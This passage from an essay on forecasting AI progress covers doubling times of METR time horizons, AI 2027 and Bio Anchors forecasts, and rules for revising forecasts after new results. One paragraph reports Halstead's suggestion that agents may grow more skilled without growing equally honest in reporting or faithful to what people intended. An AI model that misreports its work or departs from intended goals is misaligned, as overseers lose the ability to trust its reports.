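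### Wrong pace, wrong measure or missed bottleneck

Cotra's January forecast had roughly the right form but too slow a pace. Greenblatt made a similar error in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). He extrapolated from a doubling time of 170 days and estimated that it would take four years, or about 8.6 doublings, for agents to succeed at month-long tasks 80% of the time. His later essay estimates that the doubling time in 2025 was roughly three and a half months. At that pace, 8.6 doublings would take two and a half years.

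Forecasters have also expected a slowdown too soon. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, guessed that growth would start to slow that year and return to a seven-month doubling time in 2027. This was a sensible guess because AI companies had been expanding reinforcement learning from a small base, and further expansion would become expensive once it took up a large share of their computing power. As of November the doubling time was still about 3.6 months, so the slowdown forecast for 2026 has not appeared, though the doubling time could still return to seven months in 2027.

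The SWE-bench forecasts had a different problem. AI 2027 forecast 85% and the survey forecast 88%, but an agent could reach only about 84% without guessing or remembering hidden requirements. Progress was also slower than AI 2027 forecast, with a score of 74.5% in mid-2025.

A forecast can be right about a benchmark but badly wrong about the work the benchmark is supposed to represent. The 80% time horizon grew almost exactly as fast as AI 2027's model implied, yet Naam estimates that the original scenario overstates the length of real research tasks that agents can do by a factor of more than 100. Changing the assumed growth rate wouldn't fix that, since the forecast already matches the benchmark.

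Cotra suspects that the time horizon will stop being a good measure as tasks get longer. Several people can't usefully split the debugging of one failed test, but they can divide a month-long project fairly well, and a project that takes years is nearly always a collection of smaller ones. If long projects divided perfectly, an agent that could dependably do 80-hour tasks could keep making progress on a project of any size. She doubts they will divide that well, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. A colleague of hers has suggested measuring how long a whole team would need instead.

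Missed bottlenecks are harder to find in the record, partly because forecasters can mistake a bottleneck for slow progress. The best current candidate is judgment. According to Newsroom America, models in METR's November update failed to design useful tests of AI systems and did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Someone who had extended the trend for coding tasks would not have predicted either result. When an agent designs a bracket to written requirements, poor judgment matters mainly where the agent has to decide what to test.

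Halstead also suggests that agents may become more skilled without becoming equally good at reporting honestly and doing what people intended, which could eventually limit how much they speed up programming. If so, the uplift trend would flatten even though technical skill kept rising.

The pattern of results helps distinguish these errors. If a firm has assumed too slow a pace for bracket design, agents will pass most of its tests earlier than forecast. If it has missed a bottleneck, agents will keep improving on most tests but stay stuck on one. If its measure is bad, scores will rise but engineers will still reject as many designs as before.

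### Whether milestones have done better than dates

There is too little evidence to tell whether dated forecasts or sequences of milestones are more accurate. AI 2027 comes closest to a sequence of milestones, but it gives a date for almost every step, and the dates for the important steps, such as full coding automation, haven't arrived yet. The dated forecasts in this section range from Cotra's, made less than a year ahead, to others made decades ahead. A fair comparison would have the same people forecast the same outcomes in both forms and then score the forecasts.

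A forecast can get its date wrong even when most of its assumptions are right. In her best-known earlier forecast, from 2020, Cotra estimated how much computing power it would take to train an AGI and how quickly AI companies would get it, and arrived at a date centered on the 2050s. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* concludes that most of the disputed assumptions held up, including the central role of computing power, but that the date was about twenty years too late. Tom Davidson's 2023 version, which added AI speeding up its own development, moved the median only from 2053 to 2043. Someone who looked only at the date would have thrown out a mostly sound analysis, while separate forecasts for each assumption would have shown which parts to keep.

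AI 2027 offers some evidence on the other side. In February its authors used the 65% pace to estimate when AI would go from fully automating coding to superintelligence. Their estimate was late 2027 to mid-2029, or mid-2028 to mid-2030 after allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff. By November, they calculated that AI was speeding up progress as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later. The early milestones had reflected 2025 fairly accurately but were of little help in predicting how AI would affect the pace of research in 2026.

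### What to revise after a new result

Kokotajlo's method for tracking AI 2027 is to write down a detailed path, wait, check whether events are following it, and then speed up or slow down the rest. That works if the only mistake is the pace. A forecaster also has to consider that the steps are in the wrong order, and that a striking new result may be irrelevant. For the bracket forecast, a firm could write its rules down beforehand:

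| New result | What to revise |
|---|---|
| Agents reach the simple-bracket milestone in 6 months instead of 12, and related tests are also ahead | The pace. Shorten the later waits too. |
| One new model scores far above the trend on one test | Neither, until another model or another test confirms it |
| Several new models in a row handle every kind of brief except those with buckling limits | The order. Give buckling its own milestone and wait. |
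| Agents design working assemblies for 3D printing while still failing full bracket briefs | The order. Stop treating brackets as a step on the way to assemblies. |
| A benchmark's owner corrects an error in past scores | Usually neither. Correct the starting point. |
| Firms spend much more on agents | Neither. Track this in a separate forecast of adoption. |

The rule about waiting for confirmation follows Greenblatt's reasoning in the early-2026 Redwood Research essay. Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 both beat his expectations, but he considered that a fairly small reason to revise his forecast, since some models are bound to be big jumps. He revised it much more when Opus 4.6 beat his expectations again.

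To check whether progress has sped up, a firm can borrow a test from Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*. Epoch AI fitted several curves to past results and compared how well each predicted held-back results. On three of four measures, including its own capabilities index and METR's 50% horizon, the evidence favored an acceleration, apparently caused by models trained to reason. A firm could fit its old trend and a faster one to its bracket results, then switch only if the faster one better predicts the results of the next few models. This helps it avoid choosing a curve that fits the past well only because it has more adjustable numbers.

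Corrections to past measurements usually change a forecast less than they seem to. METR's March 2026 fix lowered recent time horizons by at most about a third of a doubling, which delays a forecast date by at most about five weeks if horizons double every 3.6 months. Rising spending can wrongly suggest an earlier date. OpenAI reports that the median researcher's daily use of agents reached $2,400 at list prices in October, up 62% from September. That figure reflects how much researchers value the agents, but it doesn't measure whether the agents succeed more often.

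A single report can also justify different revisions to different parts of a forecast. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) describes a loop in which better models add to research effort, and the extra effort produces better models. He became much more confident that better models add a lot of research labor. But he hardly changed his view on whether extra labor can keep speeding up research without more computing power, because a shortage of computing power could still appear later. He therefore made a large revision to when AI will automate AI research, and a smaller one to the chance that progress will then keep accelerating. Someone forecasting bracket design could likewise treat METR's report as a reason to expect better models sooner, but not as evidence that simulations will run faster or that firms will collect better design data.

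The size of a revision should depend on how well each view predicted the result and on how much the forecaster trusts the measurement. Suppose someone puts 80% on a slow model that gave a result a 4% chance, and 20% on a fast model that gave it 40%. Multiplying each model's weight by the chance it gave the result yields 0.032 for the slow model and 0.08 for the fast one, so the fast one should now get 71%. If there is an even chance that the measurement is wrong and uninformative, the fast model should instead get about 46%, midway between 20% and 71%. The forecaster should discount a redacted report in the same way, and can remove the discount if the missing evidence comes out.

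Forecasters should keep the earlier version on record, with its date and the reason for each change. Otherwise, someone who revises every quarter can always seem to have been nearly right. Lifland's adjustments show why the reasons matter. In 2025, his model's forecast for a superhuman coder was December 2028, but he set his own median at 2030 to allow for unforeseen problems. In August 2026, he was glad he had done so, and he added a smaller delay to his new forecast for the same reason. The next big surprise, in November, was that progress had sped up.
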